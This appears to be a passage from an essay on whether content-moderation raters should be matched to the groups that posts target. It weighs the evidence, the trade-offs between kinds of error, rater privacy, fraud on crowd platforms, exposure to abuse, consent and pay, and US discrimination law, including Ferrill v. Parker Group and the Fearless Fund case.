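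A platform could count how often members of the target group reported posts that stayed up, and how often users appealed a removal and won. Over several months, it could also check whether members of the group kept posting or left.

Each of these measures has weaknesses. Some people report posts they just disagree with, while others never report anything. Somebody has to decide the appeals, which raises the same question of whose standard to use. The reviewer doesn't need to know which classifier removed the post, though. Whether people stay on the platform can be measured without anybody's labels, but it depends on many things besides moderation.

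No published field trial seems to have compared classifiers trained on matched and unmatched labels. The closest precedent is *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026), which reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, with 100,000 users in each. In the later trial, the platform hid posts and comments from half of the users if the Perspective classifier scored them at 0.70 or higher. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but the researchers found no effect on how often people visited, what they read or what they wrote.

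If hiding nearly all the posts that Perspective flags as offensive doesn't measurably change behaviour, changing who labelled the training data probably won't either. A small minority could still be affected without it showing in the averages, and the 95% leaves out any coded insults that Perspective didn't flag. A trial of matching would need to recruit enough members of the target group and concentrate on the posts where the two classifiers disagree.

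Bluesky, another social network, might be a convenient place for such an experiment. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) describes how anyone can set up a labelling service there, which users can subscribe to and send reports of posts to. A community group could run two services trained on different labels. It would have to assign subscribers to them at random, since people who chose their own service would probably differ in other ways.

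### Better for whom?

Even a reliable gain in accuracy wouldn't show that a classifier had become fairer, because accuracy treats all errors alike. For example, at least three groups have a stake in how a classifier handles posts about Muslims. Muslims who read the posts want it to catch abuse, Muslims who post don't want to lose their harmless posts, and everybody else who writes about Muslims doesn't want their posts wrongly removed either.

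The next table uses an invented set of 1,000 posts to show how these interests can conflict. For simplicity, it assumes that everyone agrees which posts are harmful.

| | Trained on pooled labels | Trained on in-group labels |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught, out of 200 | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
| Members' harmless posts removed, out of 300 | 60 (20%) | 30 (10%) |
| Other people's harmless posts removed, out of 500 | 25 (5%) | 75 (15%) |
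| Overall accuracy | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Matched labels raise accuracy by only one point, but they change who is affected by the errors. The group sees less abuse and has fewer of its own posts removed, while wrongful removals of other people's posts triple. Whether this is fairer depends on how much each kind of error matters, which accuracy doesn't measure.

Neither direct test provides the data for such a table. A machine generated the statements in *ModelCitizens*, so no member of any group wrote them. People wrote the news comments that Goyal and colleagues used, but the researchers found it hard to distinguish discussion within a community from comments about it. We can therefore learn something from both studies about recognising abuse of a group, but almost nothing about whose harmless posts are removed.

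### Protection from abuse

The most detailed evidence on who is protected comes from a simulation of human moderators. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgements on whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan should be removed. They repeatedly drew teams of 20 moderators from these people, applied their decisions, and calculated how much of the toxicity perceived by each group was removed.

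Moderation teams gave better protection to users who shared their members' identities. As the share of men on a team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction in toxicity for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users did worse than others until lesbian, gay and bisexual moderators made up about 40% of the team, or about 70% when five moderators voted on each comment. With five-person votes, Black users did worse than white users until Black moderators made up about 60% of the team.

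On these figures, a pool that mirrors the population would leave some minorities less protected than everyone else, which is a better argument for matching than the *ModelCitizens* result. But the simulation didn't match moderators to comments about their own group, and its scoring may be circular. Few people rated each comment, so a Black moderator who removes a comment may be the only Black person who rated it. If her rating also counts as the group's view, some of the protection is automatic. The measure also ignores wrongful removals, so a team that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

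### Members' own posts

Wrongful removal can be severe where a community uses words that outsiders consider abusive. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested five language models against six gender-queer raters' judgments of posts containing LGBTQ slurs. When the author was a member of the group, at least six in ten of the posts each model flagged as harmful were harmless by the raters' standard. Goyal and colleagues also cite a finding that Perspective was more likely to call harmless tweets by drag queens toxic than tweets by known white supremacists.

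In-group labels could reduce such errors, but the rater often needs to know who wrote the post. Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with what Black, queer and female raters would report. For the n-word and the f-word, the scores were closer to what raters would report if an outsider had written the post. A classifier that sees only the text can't apply different standards to members and outsiders, whoever labelled its training data.

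Some researchers therefore give classifiers information about the author. *Challenger at MultiPRIDE* (2026) describes a competition to recognise reclaimed LGBTQ language in English, Italian and Spanish tweets. One version supplies only the text, while another adds information such as the author's profile description. This information could stop a platform from removing a gay man's joke, but the platform would then treat identical words differently depending on who wrote them. It would also misjudge authors who don't mention their sexuality in their profile.

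### When a post concerns two groups

Matching doesn't settle how to label an item that concerns two groups whose raters disagree. Suppose a team hires three LGBTQ raters and three Muslim raters to label an invented post, "Gay marriage goes against Islam, and Muslims should say so." In this example, 70% of LGBTQ raters and 20% of Muslim raters would call the post toxic.

| Rule for the gold label | Chance that the post gets a toxic label |
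|---|---|
| Majority of the LGBTQ raters | 78% |
| Majority of the Muslim raters | 10% |
| Toxic if either majority says so | 81% |
| Toxic only if both majorities say so | 8% |
| Toxic if at least four of the six say so | 21% |

The choice of rule matters far more here than adding another rater or two. Akhtar and colleagues combined their classifiers with the "either" rule, which counted a tweet as hateful if any group's classifier flagged it. This protects every group from being outvoted, but each added group can only cause more removals, and with enough groups the system would remove nearly everything about religion and sexuality.

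A more principled rule would let the group under attack decide. LGBTQ raters would probably judge this post, since it criticises gay marriage. But suppose another post said that no Muslim who opposes gay marriage should be allowed to teach. Muslims would then be the target, and some LGBTQ raters might see the post as self-defence. Whoever chooses the raters must first decide who is attacking whom, which is a large part of what the two groups disagree about. It is also unclear under this rule which panel a gay Muslim should join.

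Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the need for more research on what to do when pools disagree. Platforms could let users choose, as Bluesky does with its labelling services. LGBTQ users could then hide the post while Muslim users continued to see it. This works for filtering what each person reads, but not when a platform must decide whether to delete a post or suspend its author.

### When the target is a majority

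Applied consistently, matching would also send "White people have no culture" to white raters. Suppose 50% of white raters and 25% of others find this toxic, in a pool that is 60% white. By majority vote, five random raters would label it toxic 32% of the time, and five white raters 50%. Matching would therefore give extra protection to a group that already makes up most of the pool.

A team could avoid this by matching only for marginalised groups, as *ModelCitizens* in effect does by covering women but not men. The argument from knowledge gives that choice some support, because white Americans have less experience of racial abuse and a random pool seldom outvotes them. The argument that those who bear the harm should decide supports it less well, since a white person insulted for being white also bears some harm. Supporters would also have to defend the plausible claim that abuse of a marginalised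 group does more damage.

Someone would also have to draw up the list of marginalised groups, which would vary by country. Muslims are a minority in the United States and a large majority in Indonesia. If an American list were applied in Indonesia, Muslim raters would decide on posts about Muslims, but Christian raters would get no similar say over posts about Christians.

### Judging one's own cause

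Matching seems to violate the old legal principle that nobody should be a judge in their own cause, because each group decides what others may say about it. Gajewska and colleagues suspected that in-group raters, out of loyalty and vigilance, would call ambiguous posts hateful to protect their group, while out-group raters would miss subtle abuse. They offered this as a hypothesis to test on simulated raters, not as a finding about people.

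The evidence from real raters doesn't show that they generally over-flag posts about their own group. In *ModelCitizens*, Black, LGBTQ and female raters judged such posts more leniently than outsiders did. One reason may be that members also write about their group, so a strict standard would remove some of their own posts.

Supporters can also reply that outsiders aren't impartial judges, since they write many of the posts in question and bring their own prejudices. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that raters who saw a group as competent labelled more posts about it as hate speech, so a group stereotyped as incompetent may get less protection. In the Brexit study, all three Muslim migrants but none of the three Western researchers found a tweet about a "savage refugee terrorist" hateful.

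This reply shows that outsiders have no better claim to neutrality, but it doesn't show that in-group raters are neutral. The objection remains strongest for harmless posts by outsiders, because in-group raters have little to lose if the classifier removes those posts. Courts deal with a similar problem by hearing victims as witnesses without letting them write the law or pass sentence. A platform could likewise ask in-group raters what a post means and how much it hurts, then apply the same removal rule to posts about every group, though it would still have to decide who writes that rule.

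## What matching asks of raters: disclosure, exposure and consent

In-group raters must disclose which group they belong to before they can start, whether they decide the labels or only give evidence about them. They then read a lot of abuse of that group. A random pool requires no disclosure and spreads the abuse across all raters. Supporters of matching reply that it also pays members of minorities for knowledge that companies have usually ignored, and that some members may want the work.

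### Telling a stranger

Raters usually disclose their identity by filling in a form. For the chatbot tests at Google DeepMind, Weidinger and colleagues used a voluntary questionnaire that recorded age, religion and disability as well as race and gender, although they matched raters only by the last two. About a third of the raters reported anxiety and 16% reported depression. Such details help outsiders judge whose views a dataset contains, but these raters gave an AI company health information that it didn't need for matching. The raters seem to have been warier about disclosing their religion than their gender, since 8.3% preferred not to state their religion, compared with 0.6% for gender.

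Suvarna and colleagues recorded race, gender, sexuality and religion for *ModelCitizens* and say that they collected no personally identifiable information. But a few ordinary facts can identify someone in a small group. In the chatbot tests, about six of the 313 participants (1.9%) were non-binary. With an age band and an ethnicity added, each description might fit only one of them. Orlikowski and colleagues' language model learned individual raters' habits from such unique combinations of characteristics.

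Andrus and Villeneuve (2022), in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*, warn that when an organisation holds demographic data, someone may use it to discriminate, state agencies may ask for it, and people may be identifiable even after their names are removed. They cite the dating app Grindr, whose users became much less willing to share their HIV status after learning that the company had passed it to analytics firms. Andrus and Villeneuve were writing about the users of automated systems, but raters may be more exposed than users, because a platform that pays people usually has to know who they are.

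They also think that asking people directly is less risky than having someone else assign the category or letting software guess it. A platform that inferred a rater's religion from her name would avoid an awkward question but give her no chance to refuse.

### Why false claims matter most for small groups

A form is only useful if people answer it truthfully, and when the group is small, even a low rate of false answers can mean that most of the people selected are outsiders. Suppose a platform has 10,000 workers, of whom 200 (2%) belong to the group that a team wants, and all 200 say so. If 3% of the other 9,800 also claim to belong, those 294 people make up about 60% of everyone who passes the screen.

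The next table keeps the 3% rate of false claims and changes the size of the group.

| Group's share of 10,000 workers | Real members | False claims | Impostors among those who pass | Chance that impostors outnumber members on a panel of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 150 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 13.4% | 1,340 | 260 | 16% | 7% |
| 4.5% | 450 | 287 | 39% | 34% |
| 2% | 200 | 294 | 60% | 64% |
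| 1% | 100 | 297 | 75% | 84% |

Matching is therefore least reliable for the groups that a random pool is most likely to outvote. Fear of disclosure makes matching even less reliable. If half of the real members of the 2% group don't disclose their membership, impostors rise from 60% to 75% of those who claim it.

Impostors could undo most of the effect of matching. Suppose 80% of group members and 30% of outsiders would call a coded insult toxic. In a pool that is 60% impostors, only about half the raters would call it toxic if the impostors gave their own opinions. If the impostors tried to answer as members would, the labels would partly reflect what outsiders imagine the group thinks.

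The 3% is an assumption, and measured rates vary widely. *Lie for a Dime* (Chandler and Paolacci, 2017) reports four Mechanical Turk studies in which a substantial number of workers misrepresented themselves to qualify. Consistent with the table, it concludes that impostors can supply a large proportion of the responses when researchers look for a rare population. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022) cites a set of studies in which between 24% and 83% of respondents were probably impostors.

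They also describe a project that needed more than 2,000 transgender people to test questionnaires about eating disorders. Of the 2,413 people who passed the basic quality checks, 1,060 (44%) gave inconsistent answers about their gender identity, and the researchers abandoned the plan. *Food for thought*, a reply to that project, objects that the project's general warnings about Mechanical Turk rest on a single study. Inconsistent answers don't prove that someone lied. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that gender identity can be fluid and depend on context, so people who are telling the truth could contradict themselves when they have to choose from a fixed set of categories.

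Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports a University of Pennsylvania study in which between 10% and 23% of people misled researchers about whether they qualified for a paid survey on flu vaccination. If 10% of outsiders lied about belonging to a group that makes up 2% of applicants, 83% of those who passed the screening would be impostors. But people may be more willing to lie about a flu jab than about being Jewish, so that rate may not apply to identity groups.

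Surveys open to anyone with a link can attract even more fraud. *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research* (2025) classed 89% of 3,561 responses as fraudulent, and *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* (2026) classed 41% of 2,220 as fraudulent. These figures probably overstate fraud on platforms that vet their workers. Prolific, which supplied the raters for *ModelCitizens*, reports that it now invites only 13% of its waiting list and that 55% of those invited pass its entry checks. The checks include a live video selfie and a government identity document, and Prolific asks for new selfies at random intervals.

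This protects well against bots and people with several accounts. But a passport or an American driving licence doesn't show whether its holder is Muslim or gay, so Prolific's low rate of identity fraud gives little information about how many raters have lied about their religion or sexuality.

### Checking a claim without demanding proof

Stronger proof of identity would be much more intrusive than a tick box. A married gay man could show his marriage certificate, but a single man who hasn't come out might have nothing to show except private messages. A company that quizzed raters about Islam would be deciding who counts as a real Muslim, the kind of decision supporters of matching want to take away from outsiders.

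Milder checks can exclude real members too. *Assessment of Fraud Deterrence and Detection Procedures Used in a Web-Based Survey* (2025) describes a survey of Black women in which researchers tried to phone or email 448 people who had passed all but one of the final fraud checks. They reached and verified 25. Some of the other 423 may have been Black women who don't answer calls from strangers.

A team may also suspect the people it is trying to recruit. *Evaluating the Problem of Fraudulent Participants in Health Care Research* (2024) reports that some researchers doubted their participants were real because an unusually high share were marginalised. A pool of raters matched on a marginalised identity could raise the same doubt.

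Hiding the criterion is less intrusive. Chandler and Paolacci found that workers misrepresent themselves when a study states whom it wants, or when they can guess this after being excluded on an earlier attempt. Fowler and colleagues therefore screened people with a separate short survey that paid 50 cents. They called it "Improving my surveys for Turkers" and mixed the screening questions with others so that nobody could easily tell its purpose.

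A labelling team could do the same, but people would reveal their religion or sexuality without knowing why they were asked. A reasonable compromise is to pay everyone for the screening survey, explain the real purpose before the labelling starts, and delete the answers of anyone who declines. This would probably work better for a single project than for an ongoing one, because workers would soon learn which answers led to more work.

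Community organisations could also find raters. In *Managing Sophisticated Fraud in Online Research*, 3.5% of responses were eligible when the researchers recruited entirely online, compared with 64.5% after they switched to local, offline outreach. A mosque or an LGBTQ centre could introduce people without asking for documents. But this approach would bring in fewer people, and they would tend to be those most involved in the community.

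A rater who really belongs to the group may still not give her own opinion. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes a tool for catching people on Prolific who paste in text or type far fewer characters than their answers contain. If a matched rater asks a chatbot to explain why a post is offensive, the team has paid for a group member's view but received a language model's. A keystroke tool could catch this in a written explanation, but not in a rating that takes one click.

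### How matching concentrates the abuse

Goyal and colleagues collected five ratings per comment from each rater pool on 8,500 comments that mentioned LGBTQ people, or 42,500 ratings per pool. If 1,000 randomly chosen raters split that work equally, each would rate about 43 comments. If only the 4.5% of them who are LGBTQ did it, those 45 people would rate about 944 each, or 22 times as many.

Suvarna and colleagues' 828 raters averaged about 50 ratings each in 25 to 28 minutes, or roughly half a minute per rating. The next table uses that pace to estimate how long several ways of labelling the 8,500 comments would take.

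| Design | Comments per LGBTQ rater | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Random pool of 1,000, five ratings per comment | 43 | 21 minutes |
| Matched, 45 raters, five ratings | 944 | 7.9 hours |
| Matched, 45 raters, three ratings | 567 | 4.7 hours |
| Matched for a tenth of the comments, random pool for the rest | 133 | 1.1 hours |
| Matched, 425 raters, five ratings | 100 | 50 minutes |

Recruiting 425 LGBTQ raters would greatly reduce the load on each, but it would take a platform with about 9,400 workers, all willing to say whether they are LGBTQ. Matching only a tenth of the comments would reduce the load almost as much without recruiting anyone new. It could also spare LGBTQ raters the worst material if the crude slurs and threats stayed in the random pool.

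If the number of ratings stays the same, matching changes who reads abusive comments but not how many times they are read. It increases the total harm only if abuse is harder to read when it is about oneself. Suppose it is twice as hard. In the random pool, LGBTQ people would do 4.5% of the reading, so the total harm would be about 4% higher than if the comments were equally hard for everyone to read. With matching, it would be 100% higher, and all of it would fall on 45 people. Even with three ratings per comment instead of five, matching would do about 15% more harm than the random pool.

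The assumption that abusive posts are twice as hard on raters from the targeted group as on outsiders could be too high or too low. A Muslim rater who reads hundreds of posts calling Muslims terrorists may start to wonder which of her neighbours agree. Or she may have seen so many already that they bother her less than they would a newcomer, and she may feel better for doing something about them. A team could find out by giving members and outsiders the same posts and asking both groups how they feel before reading them, just afterwards and a few weeks later.

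A project that matches raters to content about their own group would have to ask them about distress, because it is easy to miss online. Fowler and colleagues cite workers who described being "brought to tears" by surveys that had them recall painful experiences. The researchers would learn of this only if the workers wrote to them. Those surveys weren't about hate speech, but harm to raters could go unnoticed in the same way.

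Some matched participants in the chatbot tests had to provoke abuse as well as read it, which is harder. Black testers, for example, sometimes had to get the chatbot to abuse Black people. Their instructions included a warning that the task "may feel uncomfortable at times".

### Too few people to share the work

Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they had planned. Because they normally let only members of a group judge dialogues about it, they ended up with fewer tests of how the chatbot treated these three groups. A team that can't recruit enough members can ask more of those it has, accept weaker protection for the group, or use outsiders for the remaining work, which means giving up matching where members' views are scarcest.

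Methods that use fewer human labels can still divide the work unequally. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, the March 2026 paper on correcting a language model with human ratings, describes a method that assigns more of the work to groups whose ratings the model predicts badly. These groups are often marginalised, and the paper warns that their members then "bear more of the annotation labor". It recommends telling them this and paying them accordingly.

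The extra work in that paper's experiments was small. People over 50 gave an average of 12.2 politeness ratings per trial, 33% more than the 9.2 they gave under random selection. Full matching in the LGBTQ example increases each member's load by more than 2,000%. If raters should get an explanation and extra pay for a third more work, the case for giving them both is much stronger under full matching.

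### Three sets of safeguards

The teams behind the three main matched studies all took precautions, though they concentrated on different risks.

| | Goyal and colleagues | Weidinger and colleagues | Suvarna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | At most 30% of comments above a set toxicity score | Rest and opt-out steps | Warnings before the task |
| Support | A chatroom for discussing the task | Well-being measures built into the task | A guide to mental health resources |
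| Pay | At least the local minimum wage | By time spent, at or above the local living wage | At least $16 an hour |
| Identity data | The recruitment company held it, and the researchers received labels under pseudonyms | A voluntary questionnaire | Demographic details but no names |

The 30% cap is the only one of these measures that directly limits how much abuse raters see. Goyal and colleagues applied it with Perspective, choosing 30% of the comments from those that scored above 0.6 and the rest from those below. The material was probably fairly mild, since the raters judged far fewer than 30% of the comments toxic. But the cap limits only the share of toxic comments, so a rater who labels 944 comments could still see 283 that score above 0.6.

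Perspective also makes mistakes, as the researchers acknowledge. It is likely to miss the coded insults that a team most wants group members to find, so the cap protects them least from the abuse that justifies matching. A limit on hours or comments per person would be cruder but harder to get around.

Paying by time, as Weidinger and colleagues did, removes the incentive to rush. It may also protect raters better than a warning. A rater paid per comment loses money whenever she stops to recover from a bad one, but a rater paid by time does not, as long as breaks count as working time. Warnings help people decide whether to begin, but they are less useful to a rater who has had enough after 300 comments.

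Goyal and colleagues split the identity data from the labels, which is a sensible precaution too, though it mainly protects raters from the researchers. The recruitment company still knows who belongs to which pool. The researchers also published the individual ratings, so anyone who identified a rater in the LGBTQ pool would learn that person's sexuality or gender identity.

### What raters need to know, and whether they can refuse

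Raters can't properly consent to matched work unless they know that their identity decided which items they got. Goyal and colleagues told their raters this. They also had the recruitment company explain that the work was a study, because raters might otherwise have assumed that their labels were only for building a classifier. In the chatbot tests, the team gave matched raters a notice saying it had used their questionnaire answers to choose their dialogues.

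Raters also need to know who will hold their answers and for how long. Andrus and Villeneuve want people to be told clearly what the data is for and who will have access to it, to be updated as new uses arise, and to have a chance to withdraw. They warn that organisations often find new uses for information after collecting it. For example, US officials developed a tool to predict which prisoners would reoffend, then used it to decide whom to send home during the Covid-19 pandemic.

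Labels can be put to new uses in the same way. A woman who agrees to rate 20 comments for a study hasn't obviously agreed to serve as a simulated juror on thousands of others. Once a dataset is public, it's hard for a team to promise withdrawal, because it can delete only its own copy. So raters should know before they start whether the team plans to publish the dataset.

Consent also means little if raters can't afford to refuse. Fowler and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which a quarter of Mechanical Turk workers got all or most of their income from the platform. In another analysis, only 4% of 2,676 workers earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. Crowd platforms often make it difficult to pay a worker who stops partway, and Mechanical Turk lets customers reject finished work and keep the data without paying.

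Not every worker is in this position. Fowler and colleagues also describe a survey of more than 4,000 American Mechanical Turk workers, who were no more financially vulnerable than the wider population and generally didn't find the work stressful. The pressure to accept unpleasant tasks probably varies widely among workers, and a team can't tell from a screening form who is short of money.

Matching adds pressure to accept upsetting work. A Muslim rater who declines to read abuse of Muslims may find that the team has no other work for her, whereas a rater in a random pool can skip an upsetting comment and move on to an unrelated one. A team could fix this by offering matched raters other work at the same rate. It could also pay those who leave early for the time they have spent.

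A real right to refuse can change the labels, however. Suppose 30% of a group's members opt out of a certain kind of post because it upsets them, and 90% of them would have called it toxic, compared with 60% of those who stay. Across the whole group, 69% would call the post toxic, so a panel of three drawn from everyone would have a toxic majority 77% of the time. A panel drawn only from those who stay would have one 65% of the time. The team shouldn't force anyone to continue, but it should record how many people opted out and of which posts. Otherwise it may conclude that the group is more lenient than it is, because the most hurt members are missing from the panel.

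### Whether the explanation changes the answers

Telling raters why they got the work may also affect how they do it. Andrus and Villeneuve discuss stereotype threat, the worry that others will see you as confirming a negative stereotype about your group. A woman who knows she was chosen to represent women might rate a sexist joke as harmless to avoid seeming humourless. Or she might overstate the offence to please the customer, as critics of matching worry. These effects could cancel out, so an unchanged average rating wouldn't show that the explanation had no effect.

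Andrus and Villeneuve present stereotype threat as a risk of collecting demographic data, but they didn't test it on raters. The closest evidence is an experiment by Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, in which people gave higher harm ratings after an interview about their own lives. A short notice works in a similar way, though it is a weaker reminder than an interview.

This isn't a good reason to hide the matching from raters. A team can explain it in neutral words and leave out the claim, included in the notice in the chatbot tests, that members are the best judges of harm to their group. It can also tell raters that it expects members to disagree and that "harmless" is as useful an answer as "toxic".

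### Pay and recognition

The argument that matching benefits raters starts from the idea that they know something valuable. Weidinger and colleagues treated lived experience much like a professional qualification. They used medical professionals for dialogues about health, fact-checkers for dialogues about public affairs, and members of a group for dialogues about that group. On this view, a Black woman who spots a veiled insult is doing skilled work. In a random pool, the majority might outvote her, and a quality check might even count her answer as a mistake.

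Matching also brings income. At $16 an hour, each LGBTQ rater would earn about $126 for the 944 comments in the earlier example, compared with less than $6 for 43 comments in the random pool. The extra pay comes from the same work as the extra exposure. Some people would be glad of that work, particularly if their alternative was duller and paid less. It is a worse bargain for someone who would otherwise have spent as many paid hours rating comments about sport.

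Raters' pay so far hardly reflects the expertise they are said to have. A living wage, or $16 an hour, is decent for crowd work, but few doctors would give medical advice for that. Goyal and colleagues turned to crowd workers partly because trained experts cost more. A company gives raters little recognition if it praises their expertise because it costs less than other expertise.

A company that runs a large platform could afford to pay matched raters more. The 42,500 ratings would take about 354 hours and cost roughly $5,700 at $16 an hour, so doubling the rate would add another $5,700. A higher rate for matched work, however, gives outsiders another reason to claim membership. But low pay wouldn't prevent false claims, since the people who lied about flu vaccination did so even for small payments, and it would be unfair to keep members' pay down because other people lie.

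Supporters also value matching because it gives group members a say. Suvarna and colleagues place their dataset in a tradition of community participation in AI, and they used in-group raters' scores as the gold labels. Raters in the chatbot tests had a say beyond their vote, because an arbitrator might read their reasons. But the team didn't tell the original raters what the arbitrator decided, so they never learned whether their argument had made a difference.

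Telling raters what happened to their labels would take very little effort. Public credit is harder, because naming someone as a gay rater reveals that he is gay. Co-authorship suited most of the Uli project's raters, who were largely activists and researchers. A crowd worker who hasn't come out to his family needs anonymity, so a team would do better to let each rater choose whether to be named.

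## Whether the law allows work to be offered by race, religion or sexuality

A company can break the law by offering matched work only to members of one group, even if the raters freely agree to it. No court seems to have ruled on identity matching in labelling. The nearest American cases concern a phone bank and a grant contest, and in both the court ruled against an organisation that had chosen people by race. European law gives companies more freedom to choose workers by identity but makes it harder to collect the information that matching requires.

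### Which raters American law protects

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), the Supreme Court held that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission enforces Title VII. Its guidance on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), *What To Do If You Experience Discrimination Related to DEI at Work*, lists the people whom Title VII protects as employees, job applicants, interns and trainees. Crowd platforms usually treat raters as independent contractors, who aren't on that list.

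Contractors can sue under Section 1981, a post-Civil War law that gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. It therefore covers freelance work as well as jobs, but it prohibits only racial discrimination.

| Basis for choosing raters | Raters who are employees | Raters who are independent contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Race | Title VII and Section 1981, with no exception for job requirements | Section 1981, with no exception for job requirements |
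| Religion, sex or sexuality | Title VII, with a narrow exception for job requirements | Neither law |

Race has a broad meaning under Section 1981. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Arabs and Jews sue under it and a related statute, because the Congress that passed them thought of both groups as races. A team that matches Jewish raters to posts about Jews therefore can't assume it is selecting only by religion. Some local laws go further than the federal ones. New York City, for example, protects independent contractors from discrimination based on religion or sexuality.

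### The phone bank that matched callers to voters

The Parker Group, a telemarketing company, phoned voters for political candidates. In about a tenth of its calls urging people to vote, it matched callers to voters by race. Black employees phoned Black voters and white employees phoned white voters, and each group had its own script. The company also put the two groups in separate rooms to make supervision easier.

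Parker Group matched callers to voters by race only when a client asked. The Northern District of Alabama's trial court decision in *Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (1997) names Governor Jim Folsom and Birmingham's mayor, Richard Arrington, among the apparent clients. The theory was that Black voters would identify more readily with "black voices" and white voters with "white voices".

Shirley Ferrill, a Black woman, made these calls as a temporary worker in the autumn of 1994, mostly for Folsom's campaign. The company laid her off straight after the election, and she sued. She lost her claim about the layoff but won her claim about how the company had assigned her work. Because a staffing agency employed her, she could not sue Parker under Title VII and had to rely on Section 1981.

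The company appealed. It admitted assigning calls and scripts by race, and the trial judge had found no evidence of racial hostility. The appeal therefore depended on whether a company can intentionally discriminate without ill will. "Clearly, the answer is yes," the Eleventh Circuit wrote in *Ferrill v. The Parker Group, Inc* (1999). Intent here means deciding on the basis of race, whatever the reason.

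The judges also considered three possible justifications:

- **Job requirements.** Title VII lets an employer insist on a particular religion, sex or national origin if the business truly needs it. Congress deliberately left race out of this exception.
- **Business necessity.** This defends a neutral rule that happens to affect groups differently, such as a test that one group passes less often. Parker's rule wasn't neutral.
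- **Affirmative action.** Employers may sometimes favour a group to remedy past discrimination. Parker had instead relied on a stereotype about how Black voters respond, and on the premise that Ferrill's race bore directly on her ability to do the job.

Parker also argued that its clients had a free speech right to choose who delivered their message, but it raised this too late for the court to consider.

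A jury had awarded Ferrill $500 in compensation and $4,000 in punitive damages. The appeal court upheld the $500, partly because she had testified that the segregation humiliated her. The company's lack of hostility didn't make the practice lawful, but the court struck out the $4,000 because punitive damages require malice or reckless indifference to a person's rights.

### How far the ruling carries over to labelling

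Parker's practice looks a lot like identity matching. In both, a company sorts workers by race at a client's request and gives each group different material. A Black rater who received mostly racist posts while white colleagues labelled comments about sport could bring a claim much like Ferrill's. A white rater who lost paid work because of the same rule might also have a claim.

A labelling company would probably weaken its position by arguing that it has a better reason than Parker had. Parker was guessing at voters' preferences, while supporters of matching believe that members of a group know more about abuse of that group. But the court objected to the premise that race determines who is suited to the work, and the argument from knowledge comes close to stating that premise. The argument that a group has a right to decide would not help the company either, since none of the exceptions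 covers it.

Good evidence might help justify offering work by race in some courts. In Wittmer v. Peters (1996), the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, let a prison boot camp prefer a Black applicant for lieutenant. Experts had testified that Black inmates wouldn't cooperate with the camp's drill-sergeant routine unless some of the officers in charge were Black. Two years later the same court refused to extend this reasoning to firefighters, and the judges in Ferrill's case declined to adopt it. Wittmer also concerned a public employer and the Constitution, not Section 1981. Even a sympathetic court would want strong evidence that the work needed Black raters, and the average differences between rater groups are mostly too small to provide it.

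In 2020 the Supreme Court made Section 1981 harder to use by requiring plaintiffs to prove that they would have been treated differently but for their race. This does little to protect a company that openly matches raters by race, because plaintiffs can use its screening rule as proof.

The exception for job requirements might protect an employer that selects raters by religion or sex, but courts read it narrowly, generally asking whether nearly everyone outside the group would be unable to do the essential work. In *ModelCitizens*, in-group and out-group panels reached the same verdict on 72.5% of posts, so an employer would struggle to show that non-Muslims can't label posts about Muslims. The employer would have a better chance with a small set of posts that outsiders have been shown to misread.

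### Contracts open to one race

The same appeal court, the Eleventh Circuit, returned to Section 1981 in *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund Management, LLC* (2024). Fearless, an investment fund, ran a contest that offered four winners $20,000 each and mentoring. Only businesses at least 51% owned by Black women could enter. The American Alliance for Equal Rights, a group that campaigns against racial preferences, sued on behalf of three business owners who weren't Black women. The court voted two to one to order a preliminary injunction that stopped the contest from closing.

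The judges considered Fearless's awards to be contracts because winners let the fund use their names and ideas for publicity in return. Fearless had maintained that the awards were gifts. An agreement to label posts for an hourly rate is much more obviously a contract.

The fund also argued that the excluded owners could look for money elsewhere. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this because it would let any funder discriminate as long as others didn't. A court would probably also reject a platform's argument that a white rater excluded from some tasks had plenty of others.

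The judges held that the contest would fail even if the exception for remedial programmes applied, because it put up an "absolute bar" to everyone who wasn't Black. A screening question that admits only Black raters does the same. No court has decided whether a team could defend a milder preference, such as recruiting extra Black raters into a pool open to everyone. The team would also have to show that it was correcting a racial imbalance, but its usual aim is to get better labels.

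The judges also thought a free speech defense of the contest was unlikely to succeed. They distinguished refusing to express a message, which the Constitution can protect, from refusing to deal with people because of their race. By that reasoning, a company may decide what its classifier should flag, but it can't justify excluding raters by race on the grounds that its dataset is a form of expression.

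The three owners had never entered the contest, but the court let them sue because they were "able and ready" to enter. It also allowed them to remain anonymous. A campaign group could bring a similar case on behalf of a few crowd workers who would have taken a matched task. The ruling was only preliminary, and the parties settled later in 2024, before a final judgment. Like the ruling in Ferrill's case, it binds only the federal courts in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, but the Ferrill opinion cites appeal courts elsewhere that also refused to create a job-requirement exception for race.

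### Federal enforcement in 2025 and 2026

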